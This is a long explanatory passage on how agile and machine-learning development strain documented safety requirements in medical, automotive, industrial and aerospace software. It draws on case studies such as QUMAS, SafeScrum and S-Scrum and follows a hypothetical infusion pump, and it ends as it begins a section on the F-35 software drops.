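# Rapid Machine Learning Development and Documented Safety Requirements

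## What do safety rules require in writing, and why does rapid development strain them?

Makers of medical devices, aircraft, cars and industrial control systems work under safety rules that demand written evidence. They must state what a product has to do and what it must never do, search for ways it could hurt someone, and show that the finished product deals with each of them. An independent party checks the evidence, and often checks it again after a change. Most software teams today instead build in cycles of a few weeks, show each version to its users, and change their minds about what they want. Machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, makes frequent change even easier and leaves an inspector less to read.

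### The written record

A requirement is a checkable written statement of what a system must do or must never do. For example, "the pump shall sound an alarm within two seconds of detecting air in the line" is a requirement, but "the pump shall be safe" is too vague to check. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and hazard analysis is the documented search for hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Traceability means recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the design, code, tests and results that address it, so that a reader can start anywhere and follow the links in both directions.

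People often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks that the product meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013), a study of a life sciences software company, repeats the usual mnemonic that verification is about building the product right and validation is about building the right product. A pump that enforces a dose limit set too high for the patient passes verification but fails validation.

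An independent assessor is a person or body outside the development team who judges whether the team followed the rules. The greater the danger, the more independent the assessor must be. For IEC 61508, the industrial control standard, the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) lists the independence required at each of four safety levels. The lowest level requires only a separate person, the middle levels may require a separate department or organisation, and the highest requires a separate organisation. A company that uses a less independent assessor should document its reasons.

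A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The trace links supply much of the evidence, and the safety case adds the reasoning for why that evidence is enough.

### An infusion pump, from hazard to test result

A hypothetical infusion pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. Too much of the drug stops the patient's breathing, so the pump must never exceed a fixed maximum dose. In the hazard analysis, the engineers start from an overdose and work back to possible causes: a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the software miscounts the motor's turns, or the software freezes with the motor running. To guard against all three, they add a limiter on its own chip that adds up the dose from the past hour and can cut the motor's power.

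Some months later, doctors ask for a limit that depends on the patient's weight. The middle column of the table shows the original chain, and the right-hand column shows what the team must now redo.

| Link | Fixed limit | Limit by body weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Pump delivers more than the permitted dose | Same hazard, new cause: a nurse enters pounds as kilograms |
| Requirement | The pump shall stop the motor before the dose in any 60 minutes exceeds 10 mg | The same, with 0.15 mg per kilogram in place of 10 mg; a new requirement that the nurse confirm the weight |
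| Design | Separate chip adds up the delivered dose every second | Chip also needs the weight, and a safe response when there is none |
| Code | One routine compares the running total with 10 | New comparison; new code to enter, confirm and store the weight |
| Test | Set 12 mg an hour; the motor must stop before the total reaches 10 mg | New tests for light, heavy and missing weights |
| Result | Version 2.3: motor stopped after 49 min 58 s, at 9.99 mg | No result yet for version 2.4 |

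The new cause is a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. A patient of 70 kg should have a limit of 10.5 mg. If the nurse types 154, the same weight in pounds, the limit becomes 23.1 mg. A simple check for absurd weights would miss the error, because some people do weigh 154 kg. The programmer's part of the change might take an afternoon, but the rest of the column takes much longer. The team must also do regression testing, which means testing that a change has not damaged something else, such as an air alarm that shares the limiter's chip. Without the trace links, the team could only retest everything or guess what the change affected.

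Safety rules pay so much attention to changes because many incidents in the field are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates. The International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2006), gives this reason in the introduction to its medical software standard, IEC 62304, for treating maintenance as being as important as development.

### What the four main standards ask for

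- **IEC 61508** (industrial control): specify each safety function, give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and use stricter techniques as the level rises.
- **IEC 62304** (medical software): carry out and document set processes for development, maintenance, risk, version control and problem reports, according to the software's safety class.
- **ISO 26262** (cars): analyse the hazards of the car's electronics, grade them from A to D, and meet the requirements for that grade from first concept to scrapping.
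- **DO-178C** (aircraft): satisfy every objective that applies to the software's level, with Level A the strictest, and keep evidence for each.

None of the four standards requires a single pass from complete specification through design and code to a test at the end, the sequence known as waterfall, though many engineers believe they all do. IEC 62304 leaves the choice of life cycle model to the manufacturer. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, in *Safety standards and Scrum*, quote a similar clause from IEC 61508, under which "any software lifecycle model may be used" so long as the developer meets the objectives. *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies behind DO-178C, stresses that DO-178C deliberately does not prescribe a life cycle. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference, which pairs each stage of specification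 with a matching stage of testing. But ISO (2018) accepts agile methods for safety-related software, on condition that nobody uses them to skip safety measures or the fundamental documentation.

Safety standards do not require waterfall development, but the habits around them generally favour it. Stålhane and colleagues note that committees wrote these standards with plan-driven projects in mind. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, complains that the chapter order and a diagram in IEC 62304 suggest a fixed sequence, and it does not expect a new edition before 2028 or 2029. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) reports that aerospace companies stayed with waterfall because it suited the demand for early, detailed requirements and matched hardware schedules. Assessors are used to waterfall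 too. ZVEI's *Introduction to the combined Application of Agile & Safety* (2021), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association, advises car suppliers to assume that their auditors know little about agile practice. A team that follows the rules may therefore still have to spend weeks convincing others that it does.

### Sprints and the Agile Manifesto

A sprint is a fixed development cycle, usually one to four weeks, that ends with working software. The term comes from Scrum, the most widely used agile method. A Scrum team keeps a backlog, a ranked list of everything anyone wants from the product. At the start of each sprint, the team takes as many of the top items as it can finish. It meets briefly every day, and at the end it demonstrates the result to customers and reorders the list based on their reactions. The pump team might build the air alarm in one sprint and learn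 from a nurse at the demonstration that the limit by body weight matters more than anything else on the list.

This thinking goes back to *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), a page of text by seventeen software developers. It ranks people and their interactions above processes and tools, working software above comprehensive documentation, collaboration with the customer above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. It adds that the lower-ranked things also have value, and Fitzgerald and colleagues observe that these matter most in regulated work. An assessor judges a pump maker largely by its processes, documents and plans.

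### Late changes, thin records and frequent releases

Stålhane and colleagues propose that a software expert, a domain expert and an assessor go through a safety standard together and judge whether ordinary Scrum would satisfy each software requirement. In the software part of IEC 61508, they found 15 requirements that need some adaptation, out of 183 in the five sections concerned. They found 20 in the railway standard and 6 in a nuclear one. These are judgements made on paper, and the researchers acknowledge that assessors differ over what counts as proof. But the counts suggest that Scrum conflicts with the standards in only a few places, and adapted versions of Scrum concentrate on those.

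Late changes are one source of strain. One principle attached to the Manifesto is to welcome new requirements even late in development. DO-178C calls for an impact assessment of any change to a document that a team has approved and frozen as a baseline, even if the customer requested the change. That assessment can reopen work from earlier sprints. In the experience of Stålhane and colleagues, safety requirements stay fairly stable while functional requirements, which describe features, change a great deal. This stability helps only if functional changes don't affect safety requirements. For example, the pump team received dosing by weight as a feature request, but it ended up in the hazard analysis.

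Rapid development also strains safety rules by leaving thin records. Agile teams replace many documents with conversation, which an assessor cannot inspect a year later, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that these teams typically leave few traceable items. The records need not be long documents, since neither IEC 62304 nor DO-178C prescribes how to package the evidence. Stålhane and colleagues think a photo of a whiteboard might be enough to record a design change, if the assessor agrees. The difficulty is creating trace links by hand, over and over. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) attributes the slow spread of agile methods in aerospace mostly to manual documentation and tracing.

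Frequent delivery also means frequent formal approval, which Fitzgerald and colleagues describe as a major undertaking for several departments at once. If full retesting and assessment of the pump takes three weeks, a team that releases once a year spends three weeks of the year on it, but a team that releases every four weeks has only one week in four left for development. Umer, who describes the use of Scrum on Level A avionics software, reports the same kind of burden: verification work increased because the same activities were repeated in every sprint.

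Teams can reduce this strain by separating sprints from releases. ZVEI does not expect full safety maturity at the end of each sprint, and a version for the test track can have less evidence behind it than one for public roads. The Forum for Aeronautical Software likewise accepts informal early builds if the team claims no certification credit for them. This helps a company that works in two-week sprints and ships once a year, but not one that wants to ship every few weeks.

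Requirements for independence also conflict with rapid development, though less obviously. Scrum favours a small team that does all its own work, including testing. For many checks, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to verify the work, and it requires that quality assurance staff have the authority to insist on corrections. A six-person team in which everybody helps with everything therefore has to record who was independent of which work.

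### Why training differs from ordinary coding

So far the developers have known what they built. A programmer who decides that the motor stops at 10 mg writes a line that compares two numbers, and a colleague can read it. Machine learning does not give them such a line to read. When ZVEI compared ISO 26262 and Scrum in 2021, ISO 26262 dealt only briefly with configuration and calibration data and Scrum did not cover data handling, although more and more car functions already depended on data.

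Suppose the pump maker adds a learned component that suggests an infusion rate from the patient's age, weight, pulse and breathing. Nobody writes the rule. The engineers choose a general formula f(x; w), in which x stands for the patient's readings and w for a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, perhaps millions of them. They collect n past cases, each with the rate y that a good doctor chose, and define the average error:

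L(w) = (1/n) × Σ error( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

A training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers have written down a goal and a set of examples, and they find out how the component treats a particular patient afterwards, by running it.

Training to reduce L fits badly with a requirement that contains the word "never", because L is an average and such a requirement covers every patient. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, 20 of them small children, with an error of 1 on every case. Further training cuts the error on the adults by one per cent and doubles it on the children. The average falls from 1 to about 0.992, so the component has improved by the only measure the training program uses.

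The learned component also breaks the trace chain between a requirement and the code that implements it. In the limiter, one routine implements one requirement. That routine makes a single comparison, so a test just below the limit and one just above it cover most of what can go wrong there. In the learned component, there may be no particular group of weights that implements "small children get less", since the same weights help produce the rate for everyone. Testers have no visible boundary to test around, so they have to sample many patients and hope the sample includes the difficult cases.

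Retraining makes this worse, and machine learning teams retrain often, whenever they have new data or a better method. After an ordinary change, engineers can compare the old and new code to see which lines differ, then follow the trace links to the tests those lines affect. After retraining, nearly every weight may differ and any behaviour may have changed, even behaviour nobody meant to change, so the impact assessment cannot safely rule out any test. Each retraining therefore requires the full three weeks of review calculated earlier.

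Engineers can keep part of the old chain by leaving the limiter in place. Ordinary code passes on the smaller of the suggested and permitted rates, so the overdose requirement keeps its design, routine and tests however often the team retrains the model. The limiter does not catch a rate that is under the limit but still wrong for the patient, such as one too low to relieve the pain. For that hazard, the team would need a checkable requirement on the learned behaviour.

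## How do teams work in short cycles and still satisfy a safety standard?

A company that needs three weeks to check a release can release more often only if it does most of the checking during development. Fitzgerald and colleagues studied QUMAS, a life sciences software company in Cork, Ireland, that reorganised its work on this principle. Its software helps drug and device makers manage their controlled documents, quality records and applications to regulators. From its founding in 1994, QUMAS followed the waterfall sequence, and its quality department typically audited a product for release no more than once a year. The company then spent about two years moving to a modified Scrum, which the researchers call R-Scrum, for "regulated Scrum".

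### A three-week sprint at QUMAS

When a QUMAS developer starts a design task, a template opens automatically, with places for the business rules, user actions, access rights and error handling. The developer fills it in, writes the code, and writes unit tests, which are small automated tests of single pieces of code. The work then goes through four checks.

| When | Who or what checks | What the check covers |
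|---|---|---|
| Every task | Fellow developers, in a "dev check" | Design page is current, code is in the shared store and meets the coding rules, unit tests have run |
| Every four hours | Build server | New code builds and passes more than a thousand unit tests, which takes 40 to 60 minutes |
| Within three days of each sprint | Quality department | Team followed the procedure, trace links exist, finished tasks really are finished |
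| Before release | Quality department, after a "hardening" sprint | No open issues; user documentation and download files are ready |

The largest addition to ordinary Scrum is a quality audit after every sprint. Quality staff, who work independently of the developers, attend the sprint review and then spend about half a day on the audit. They record their findings and the root cause in a non-conformance report, and the team puts the corrections on the backlog for a later sprint. Fitzgerald and colleagues call this continuous compliance, meaning that the company produces and checks its evidence in every cycle rather than once at the end.

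A vice-president at QUMAS told the researchers that the company could "theoretically release after every sprint". In practice, it runs the hardening sprint before a release to turn the output of earlier sprints into something a customer can install. The team can therefore leave a non-conformance open for a few weeks while development continues, but must resolve it by the release.

The audits would take far longer if someone had to assemble the trace links first. Every QUMAS task has an entry in an issue tracker, where the team lists its work. When developers check in code (add it to the shared store), they name the task it belongs to, and the tools record the link. If a developer forgets, the dev check flags the omission as an error. Unit tests go in with the code, so they link to it automatically. An auditor can start from a requirement and move through the user story (a short description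 of a feature from the user's side), the task, the design page, the code, the code review, the build and the tests, or look up which build fixed a particular bug. The tools create and update the links during daily work, which the researchers call living traceability. Before the change, QUMAS staff gathered documents from time to time to reconstruct the same chain.

### What QUMAS gained, by its own account

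Outside auditors examine QUMAS's development process about once a month. Their audits used to take two days but now take less than one and often end with no open issues. The product manager and the test manager no longer have to attend. QUMAS believes it could deliver a customer's request in five to six weeks if necessary. Several customers bought a new product before its formal release, after seeing the parts that already worked.

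The change also had drawbacks. The quality department now audits every three weeks. Managers felt that planning had become short-sighted because the backlog usually reached only two releases ahead, although one conceded that the old long-term plans had not always come true. Developers had to learn to write testable stories. The Scrum Master, who coordinates the team's work, gave "the product shall be scalable" as an example of a bad one.

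All of this comes from one company, QUMAS. The researchers held six workshops there over 15 months and had full access to its documents and tools, but two of the paper's four authors worked for the company, and the figures come from its managers. The five to six weeks are an estimate. The study is qualitative and gives no defect rates from before and after the change. The shorter audits are the best-supported result because outsiders conducted them, but they show that auditors found the evidence faster, not that the software had fewer faults.

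The risk also depends on the product. If QUMAS's software fails, a drug company may lose a record or accept an invalid electronic signature. That can be serious, but the software does not control the delivery of a painkiller into a vein, as an infusion pump's software does. QUMAS manages risk by ranking tasks and bugs from P1 (critical) to P4 (cosmetic). A pump maker needs a hazard analysis and needs to know which features in the current sprint affect that analysis.

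### SafeScrum and the two backlogs

Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, developed SafeScrum, a version of Scrum intended to satisfy IEC 61508. In *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) reserve the sprints for software development. Before the first sprint, the company works through the standard's opening phases, which cover concept, scope, hazard and risk analysis, and overall safety requirements. After the last sprint, it validates the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of the whole system.

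The results of the hazard analysis go into a safety backlog as requirements, which are more stable than the features in the functional backlog. Cross-references connect the two backlogs. In the pump example, the feature "set the limit by body weight" would reference the safety requirement "stop the motor before the dose exceeds the limit", so a developer who picks up the feature would see at once that it affects a hazard. Alternatively, the team can keep a single list and tag the safety items.

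These researchers found few conflicts between Scrum and IEC 61508, partly because their arrangement uses Scrum for less of the work. On a first pass through 372 clauses and bullet points, they marked 49 as doubtful or incompatible with Scrum. They reduced these to 15 after further discussion and after moving most of the planning out of the sprints. Seven of the 15 concern documentation and proof of conformance. For a test session, the researchers propose giving the assessor a printout of the test scripts and the log of the results along with the whiteboard photo.

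SafeScrum adds a second group, the alongside engineering team, to keep some of the testing independent of the developers. In *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018) put independent testers on this team to run some of the acceptance tests during the sprint. The two teams agree on who writes which tests and may share design sessions. However, the researchers warn against working too closely together, since a tester who helps shape the design is less independent of it.

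At the daily meeting, each developer answers Scrum's usual three questions and a fourth, whether the completed work affected safety. If it did, the general meeting ends and the people with the right knowledge stay to resolve the issue. If they cannot, they bring in a safety expert, and after that the assessor. If a developer doesn't know whether the work affected safety, someone such as the safety manager must follow up. Myklebust and colleagues also found that some assessors take "unit" to mean a functional unit, while programmers mean a small chunk of code, so an assessor and a developer can agree that "unit testing" is complete and mean different things.

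### Impact analysis in every sprint

Before anyone changes a system that already has a safety integrity level, IEC 61508 requires a change impact analysis, which assesses whether the change could reduce safety. Companies usually complete the whole analysis before they start programming, which delays the work and cannot cover problems that only programming reveals. In *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues split the analysis into a shorter first phase, which covers a group of changes before development, and a second phase during the sprints.

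At sprint planning, the team considers whether the detailed requirement or its design could affect safety, possibly using a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part might fail and what would follow. At the sprint review, the team assesses every change that the product owner, who speaks for the customer, makes to the backlog. For a simple change, the developer records why it is simple. For other changes, the team uses the trace links to find the affected code, reviews that code for safety, and decides whether to make the change. The Scrum Master adds each decision to an impact report, so the team builds the assessor's report as it builds the product.

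The researchers quote an anonymous developer: "After the first sprint, everything is maintenance of an existing system". If that is right, impact analysis has to become routine. But the proposal has a weak point, because the developer who wants to make a change also decides whether it is "simple" or needs the longer analysis. Dosing by weight could easily have looked like a small change to a formula. Stålhane and colleagues describe the method as conceptual, and at the time of writing no company had applied it.

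The team consults the assessor whenever it finds a possible deviation from the standard or cannot agree on what the standard means, so the assessor does not have to attend every sprint. This can lead to many short consultations instead of one long visit at the end. It exposes misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct. It also puts the assessor's independence at risk, because an assessor who has advised on a design for a year must then judge the result of that advice. A company can reduce the risk by having one person answer questions and another sign the final assessment.

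The evidence that SafeScrum works in industry comes mostly from its developers. SINTEF's *SafeScrum* reports that certification bodies said in 2015 they would accept the approach, and that the next edition of IEC 61508 will mention incremental development and include more on regression testing. An agile coach at the firm InTraffic told ICT Group that the firm's SafeScrum projects consider how everything they do affects safety, but the coach gave no results. *Introducing agile practices into development processes of safety critical software* calls SafeScrum's practices well justified but its safety assurance "still a work in progress".

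SINTEF also reports that on some projects the safety case appeared as much as half a year after programming had finished. Sprints had shortened the programming, but teams still left the argument for safety until the end. SINTEF's answer was an "agile safety case", which the team starts on the first day of the project.

### Students, a smart home and a late hazard analysis

SafeScrum puts the main hazard analysis before the first sprint, but the design keeps changing afterwards. In *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017) tested an extension called S-Scrum, which repeats the hazard analysis inside each sprint. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in which the analyst looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. For the pump, an unsafe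 control action would be starting the motor before the nurse has confirmed the patient's weight, even though every part works. STPA needs only a rough design to start, and the analyst can refine the results as the design grows.

Fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart, each with 400 planned hours, built a smart home system between March 2016 and March 2017. It included a smoke alarm, a door opener and an automatic parking system. They used ordinary Scrum for five three-week sprints, then switched to S-Scrum, which adds safety analysis. The analysis produced 6 hazards and 15 safety requirements in the sixth sprint, and 10 hazards and 24 requirements in the seventh. The team could trace every requirement to a hazard, and accepted all but one requirement in each sprint. But it mitigated only 3 of the 6 hazards in the sixth sprint and 6 of the 10 in the seventh. Both sprints ended with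 working software that still had known hazards, so a product that is ready to demonstrate may still be far from safe to use.

Thirteen students rated 15 aspects of agility on a five-point scale. Most scores fell slightly when they used S-Scrum, and the score for the timing of planning was strongly negative. In interviews, the students said they received safety requirements at the sprint planning meeting, too late to shape the design, so they sometimes started designing and testing without them. Some cared more about features than safety. The safety expert worked in another room at different hours, and nobody had defined when a safety requirement counted as finished.

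The researchers then put one safety expert inside the team and kept another outside it, and the two met every week. They moved the first discussion of safety requirements to about a week before sprint planning, and wrote acceptance criteria in the form "given this state, when this happens, then the system must do that." Most agility scores stayed good. The safety counts were lower in the tenth sprint than in the seventh because the new internal expert was still learning STPA and the team did the analysis only once. The counts rose in the eleventh sprint.

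These counts are a poor measure of safety, because a team may find more hazards after building more dangerous features or after getting better at finding them. One of the researchers served as both product owner and safety expert in the first S-Scrum sprints, the participants were students, and nobody tried to certify the smart home. The timing problem is more convincing, because the students described how it affected their work and the two industrial practitioners the researchers interviewed recognised it too.

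### A medical-device team inside a plan-driven project

Heeager and Nielsen (2020), in *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, studied a software team at a large Danish pharmaceutical company that had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company was developing a medical device with embedded software, and more than 100 people worked on the project under a V-model with fixed milestones. The software team, which grew to 30, introduced Scrum on its own initiative and settled on two-week sprints. The researchers conducted 27 interviews in two rounds over almost two years, observed meetings and read project documents.

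The sprints helped the team break work into small pieces and estimate it, and short daily meetings and a task board worked well for coordination. But the company kept its strict document hierarchy, with the hazard analysis near the top, and changing a high-level document still required a long approval process. Marketing staff had written the early product requirements, some of which were vague, over-specific or in conflict with one another. The software team had no customer or product owner to consult, and eventually gave that role to its own software architect, who had neither the knowledge nor the authority for it. Late in the project, the team persuaded the company to rewrite the requirements.

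Testing suffered most. The rules required a colleague to review every task and unit tests to cover every condition and decision in the code. Developers often left both unfinished at the end of a sprint and moved on to new features, partly because managers wanted new functions in the prototype to show to senior management and marketing. The untested code went into the next build, and errors then appeared in the system test, where each one required a formal report and a documented correction. The team worked in short cycles but postponed part of the checking, the opposite of what QUMAS did.

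The developers also wrote many documents only to prove compliance. Few people read them, and the team shared what it knew by talking. Heeager and Nielsen suggest that a team should treat compliance and knowledge sharing as separate purposes of documentation. This makes sense for the team's own notes. If it goes too far, though, the documents written for the regulator will not accurately describe the device, and only people on the team will know how it works.

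### Advice for medical software

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, publishes a technical report, TIR45, for teams that work in short cycles. The current edition, *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices* (2023), recommends ways to use agile methods while complying with international standards and FDA rules. Greenlight Guru's *AAMI TIR45*, a page by a vendor of quality software, notes that the FDA recognises TIR45 as a consensus standard. TIR45's first recommendation is to apply agile values in a way that strengthens the company's quality management system, so a team cannot drop a required record just because Scrum doesn't require it.

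TIR45 also advises an early, stable architecture. For the pump, this would mean deciding before the first sprint to run the dose limiter on its own chip, because that choice determines which later changes can affect the overdose hazard. According to the Johner Institute's summary of the report, change management has to be strong because teams are tempted to make quick changes at the expense of quality. The documentation has to serve both the developers and the regulator, which the Danish team's documentation did not do.

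TIR45 divides the work into layers and allows a different definition of "done" at each. According to Medical Device HQ's *Agile development practices*, "done" for a task might include an updated design document and a check of test coverage. A release can have a stricter definition than a sprint, much like QUMAS's hardening sprint. The Johner Institute, which supports agile methods for medical devices, finds that a definition of done improves the records if it covers documentation. It also considers the gap between a whole project and a single user story too large. The 2023 edition of TIR45 reorganised the text, updated its references and added chapters on agile practices, but the institute does not consider the changes revolutionary.

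### Trace links made by tools

QUMAS used a set of commercial tools, but a small company can build much of the same chain with the tools its programmers already have. Stirbu and Mikkonen (2021), in *Introducing Traceability in GitHub for Medical Software Development*, present a prototype for GitHub, the most popular site for sharing and reviewing code. Each user need and requirement is entered as an "issue", a numbered entry labelled by type. Developers submit each code change as a "pull request" and state in it which requirement the change resolves. Colleagues must review the pull request before the code joins the product. Each test carries the number of its requirement. A small program updates the links when someone adds an issue or pull request, so the developer mostly has to enter the new item and name its parent.

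Dantas Macedo, Fernandes and Ferreira Ribeiro (2025), in *CertiA360*, address a harder case, an aerospace project that keeps its requirements, tasks and code in three separate systems. Their tool copies all three into one database and looks for gaps in the links. When someone requests a change, it maps every requirement, piece of code and test that the change affects. It can also freeze a baseline, a record of which versions belong to a release.

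CertiA360 is a proof of concept. Aerospace experts who gave feedback thought it might reduce manual work, but case studies on real projects were still to come. The tool also hasn't been qualified. Under the aviation rules, a team must show that a tool is dependable enough for the job before using its unverified output in place of a required check. Until CertiA360 is qualified, engineers have to check the map themselves, which uses up some of the time it saves.

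Language models can propose unrecorded links between requirements and tests, and can draft missing design descriptions from the code. Suppose a product has 200 requirements and 1,000 tests, which makes 200,000 possible pairs, of which 1,000 are real links. A model that finds 95 per cent of the real links and wrongly accepts one in 200 of the other pairs will propose 950 correct links and 995 false ones. Reviewers can reject the false links, but they must read nearly 2,000 proposals to do so. They will not see the 50 real links that the model missed, and a later impact analysis that relies on the reviewed links will skip the tests in those 50.

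QUMAS's method avoids most of this problem because developers link code to its task while doing the work, so nobody has to infer their intent months later. Language models are therefore more useful for old code that has no links, or for flagging suspicious links, than for replacing the links developers record at check-in.

### Cheap documents and true ones

An automatic link shows only that somebody connected two items. For example, the pump's new limit is 0.15 mg per kilogram, so a test with a 70 kg patient checks that the motor stops before 10.5 mg. The test could carry the right requirement number and pass even if the programmer had ignored weight and written 10.5 into the code. The trace report would then show a requirement with code, a test and a good result, but a 40 kg patient could receive far too much of the drug.

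An auditor can break the code on purpose to find out whether a test checks the requirement it is linked to. For example, if the auditor replaces a weight calculation with a fixed number and the linked test still passes, the test does not check the requirement. Programmers call this mutation testing, and it takes little effort when the tests run automatically.

A language model that writes the design description from the code will describe what the code does, mistakes included. If the team also has the model write the requirement from the same code, verification always succeeds, because the requirement only restates the program. The requirement has to come from the hazard analysis or the user, and somebody has to write or approve it before comparing it with the code.

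Readers also keep documents accurate. At QUMAS, each developer's task included the design page, and the dev check covered it every time. Stirbu and Mikkonen keep design documents next to the code, so one review covers both. The Danish team's compliance documents had few readers to notice errors, and a tool that produced ten times as many documents would not have added readers.

### What the successes depended on

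No controlled study compares these cases, and QUMAS is the only clear success. Still, four conditions help explain why its short cycles worked and why the others had trouble.

These methods depend first on a stable intended use. QUMAS kept adding features to the same kind of software for the same regulated customers. SafeScrum's separate backlogs likewise assume that safety requirements stay the same while features change. For example, the requirement that a fire alarm respond before a fire gets out of control would still apply after almost any redesign of its control panel. If the pump moves from hospitals to patients' homes, where no nurse checks the weight, the safety backlog itself is out of date and cross-references to it are falsely reassuring. Plans that let a regulator approve changes in advance also depend on a stable intended use.

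Hazards also need to be on the list early, as the Stuttgart students found when they had to design without safety requirements. An early list is rarely complete, so teams need to start one before the first sprint and be able to add to it later. Stålhane and colleagues cite a tutorial by Morsicato and Shoemaker, who discovered most hazards as their system evolved. The Danish company had an early hazard analysis but had made it very hard to change.

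Tests must be quick to rerun. QUMAS could repeat its whole unit test suite in an hour, so it did not have to rely on trace links to choose the right tests, and a missing link did less harm. Hardware makes this difficult. At 12 mg an hour, the pump takes 50 minutes to reach its original limit of 10 mg, so a single test of that limit on the real device takes about as long as QUMAS's entire suite. A simulator can speed up most of the testing, but it cannot show that the real chip cuts power to the real motor.

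Finally, somebody outside development has to be able to block a release. QUMAS and the Danish company both wanted to show new features. Sales staff at QUMAS gave demonstrations from validated builds, and the quality department refused any release with an open issue. The Danish team had strict rules for unit tests, but its managers prioritized new functions, and code went forward without meeting those rules. QUMAS's software was easier to test, so the veto doesn't fully explain the difference, but it did mean that postponing a test also postponed the release.

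## Where has rapid development under safety rules gone wrong?

Several dozen teams develop a modern car, along with suppliers who run their own projects. But R-Scrum and SafeScrum both assume that a single team controls the whole product. In *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019) found that neither method explains how to divide safety work among teams. Frameworks that coordinate many agile teams, such as the Scaled Agile Framework, include no safety analysis or certification work.

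The researchers then asked three practitioners what went wrong in their companies. Two were experts on development processes and tools at different carmakers, and the third was a senior software engineer at a medical device company. Three people are too few to show how common a problem is, but all three were working on their companies' move to agile development and could describe its difficulties in detail.

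### Many teams and one safety argument

Suppose one team on the infusion pump changes how often the motor reports its position. The limiter team counts those reports, so its running total of the dose may now be wrong. Six teams form 15 pairs that might affect each other this way, and 36 teams form 630. Most pairs never will, but someone has to identify the ones that do. Car companies often give such decisions to a central group, which becomes a bottleneck. The practitioners wanted each team to maintain its own part of the safety case, with automatic checks that the parts still fit together. None of them used a safety case built this way, probably because the published versions depend on a particular architecture or set of tools.

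Neither method has a rule for products that mix critical and non-critical parts. ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for harmless functions, but many car components contain both harmless and dangerous functions, and the usual tools assign one safety grade to the whole component. A programmer who changes a harmless function then has to follow the same procedure as for a dangerous one. The pump's engineers avoided this by putting the limiter on its own chip, but Steghöfer and colleagues point out that carmakers cannot always separate functions so cleanly.

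Carmakers also sell the same software in many versions. Ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations. The safety case has to cover every combination that reaches a customer, but developers do not always know which ones those are. Working with suppliers adds further delay. When a carmaker changes its requirements, it sends the supplier a new document, and the supplier has to update its database and trace links by hand before it can work out how the change affects the design, so two-week sprints on both sides do little to speed up the process.

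The practitioners wanted to stop producing all safety arguments in one "big bang" shortly before an audit. They could not say how large a change must be to require a new safety argument. They also had no reliable way to tell which changes need a formal change request, so their companies filed more requests than necessary.

*Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues, 2018) draws on a literature review and a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies. The team screened 1,986 search results and kept 34 papers, the oldest from 2006. Nine of the papers report trouble with heavy documentation, nine with planning before the first sprint, six with standards that encourage a waterfall mindset, and four with the conflict between flexibility and safety. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, which may differ from what troubles companies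 most.

Most of the remedies in the 34 papers concern work inside a sprint. Few concern tools and structures that outlast a single project, although the six companies saw the greatest need there. Their experts complained that trace links were missing and that there were too many layers of requirements for anyone to keep the safety requirements up to date during continuous development.

### Trace links that did not support the evidence

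Gaps in traceability also appear in submissions to regulators. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the trace information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the FDA and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to judge the products' safety in good time. Manufacturers prepared this material for inspection, so the links that teams keep only for themselves are unlikely to be better.

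*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports a failed attempt to find the root causes of a quality problem. Researchers working with a company's pre-release test organisation needed to link requirements to other products of the development process, but too many of the links were missing. *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) reports that many projects end up with incomplete and inaccurate links, and that the link-finding software it presents had promising results in research but ran into difficulties on commercial projects.

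Poor trace links are a nuisance for auditors, but they matter more if they also lead to faulty products. Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder compared the completeness of trace links in 24 open-source projects with the number of defects. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a collection of short papers by specialists, summarises their finding that traceability significantly affects a component's defect rate. More complete links went with fewer defects. This comparison alone does not show that the links prevent faults, because a careful team may both record its links and write better code.

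An experiment by Mäder and Alexander Egyed makes a causal effect more likely. They gave 71 people maintenance tasks on unfamiliar software, some with trace links and some without. People with the links worked about a quarter faster and produced about 50% more correct solutions. Neither study involved products under safety rules, but both suggest that trace links are useful even when no auditor requires them.

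### The F-35 and the six-month software drop

The best-documented case of rapid development going wrong in a large programme is the F-35, a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. In 2018 the US Department of Defense began Block 4, a modernisation that adds weapons, sensors and other functions through new hardware and software. The department planned to deliver a software package, called a drop, every six months. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes the method as "loosely based on Agile".

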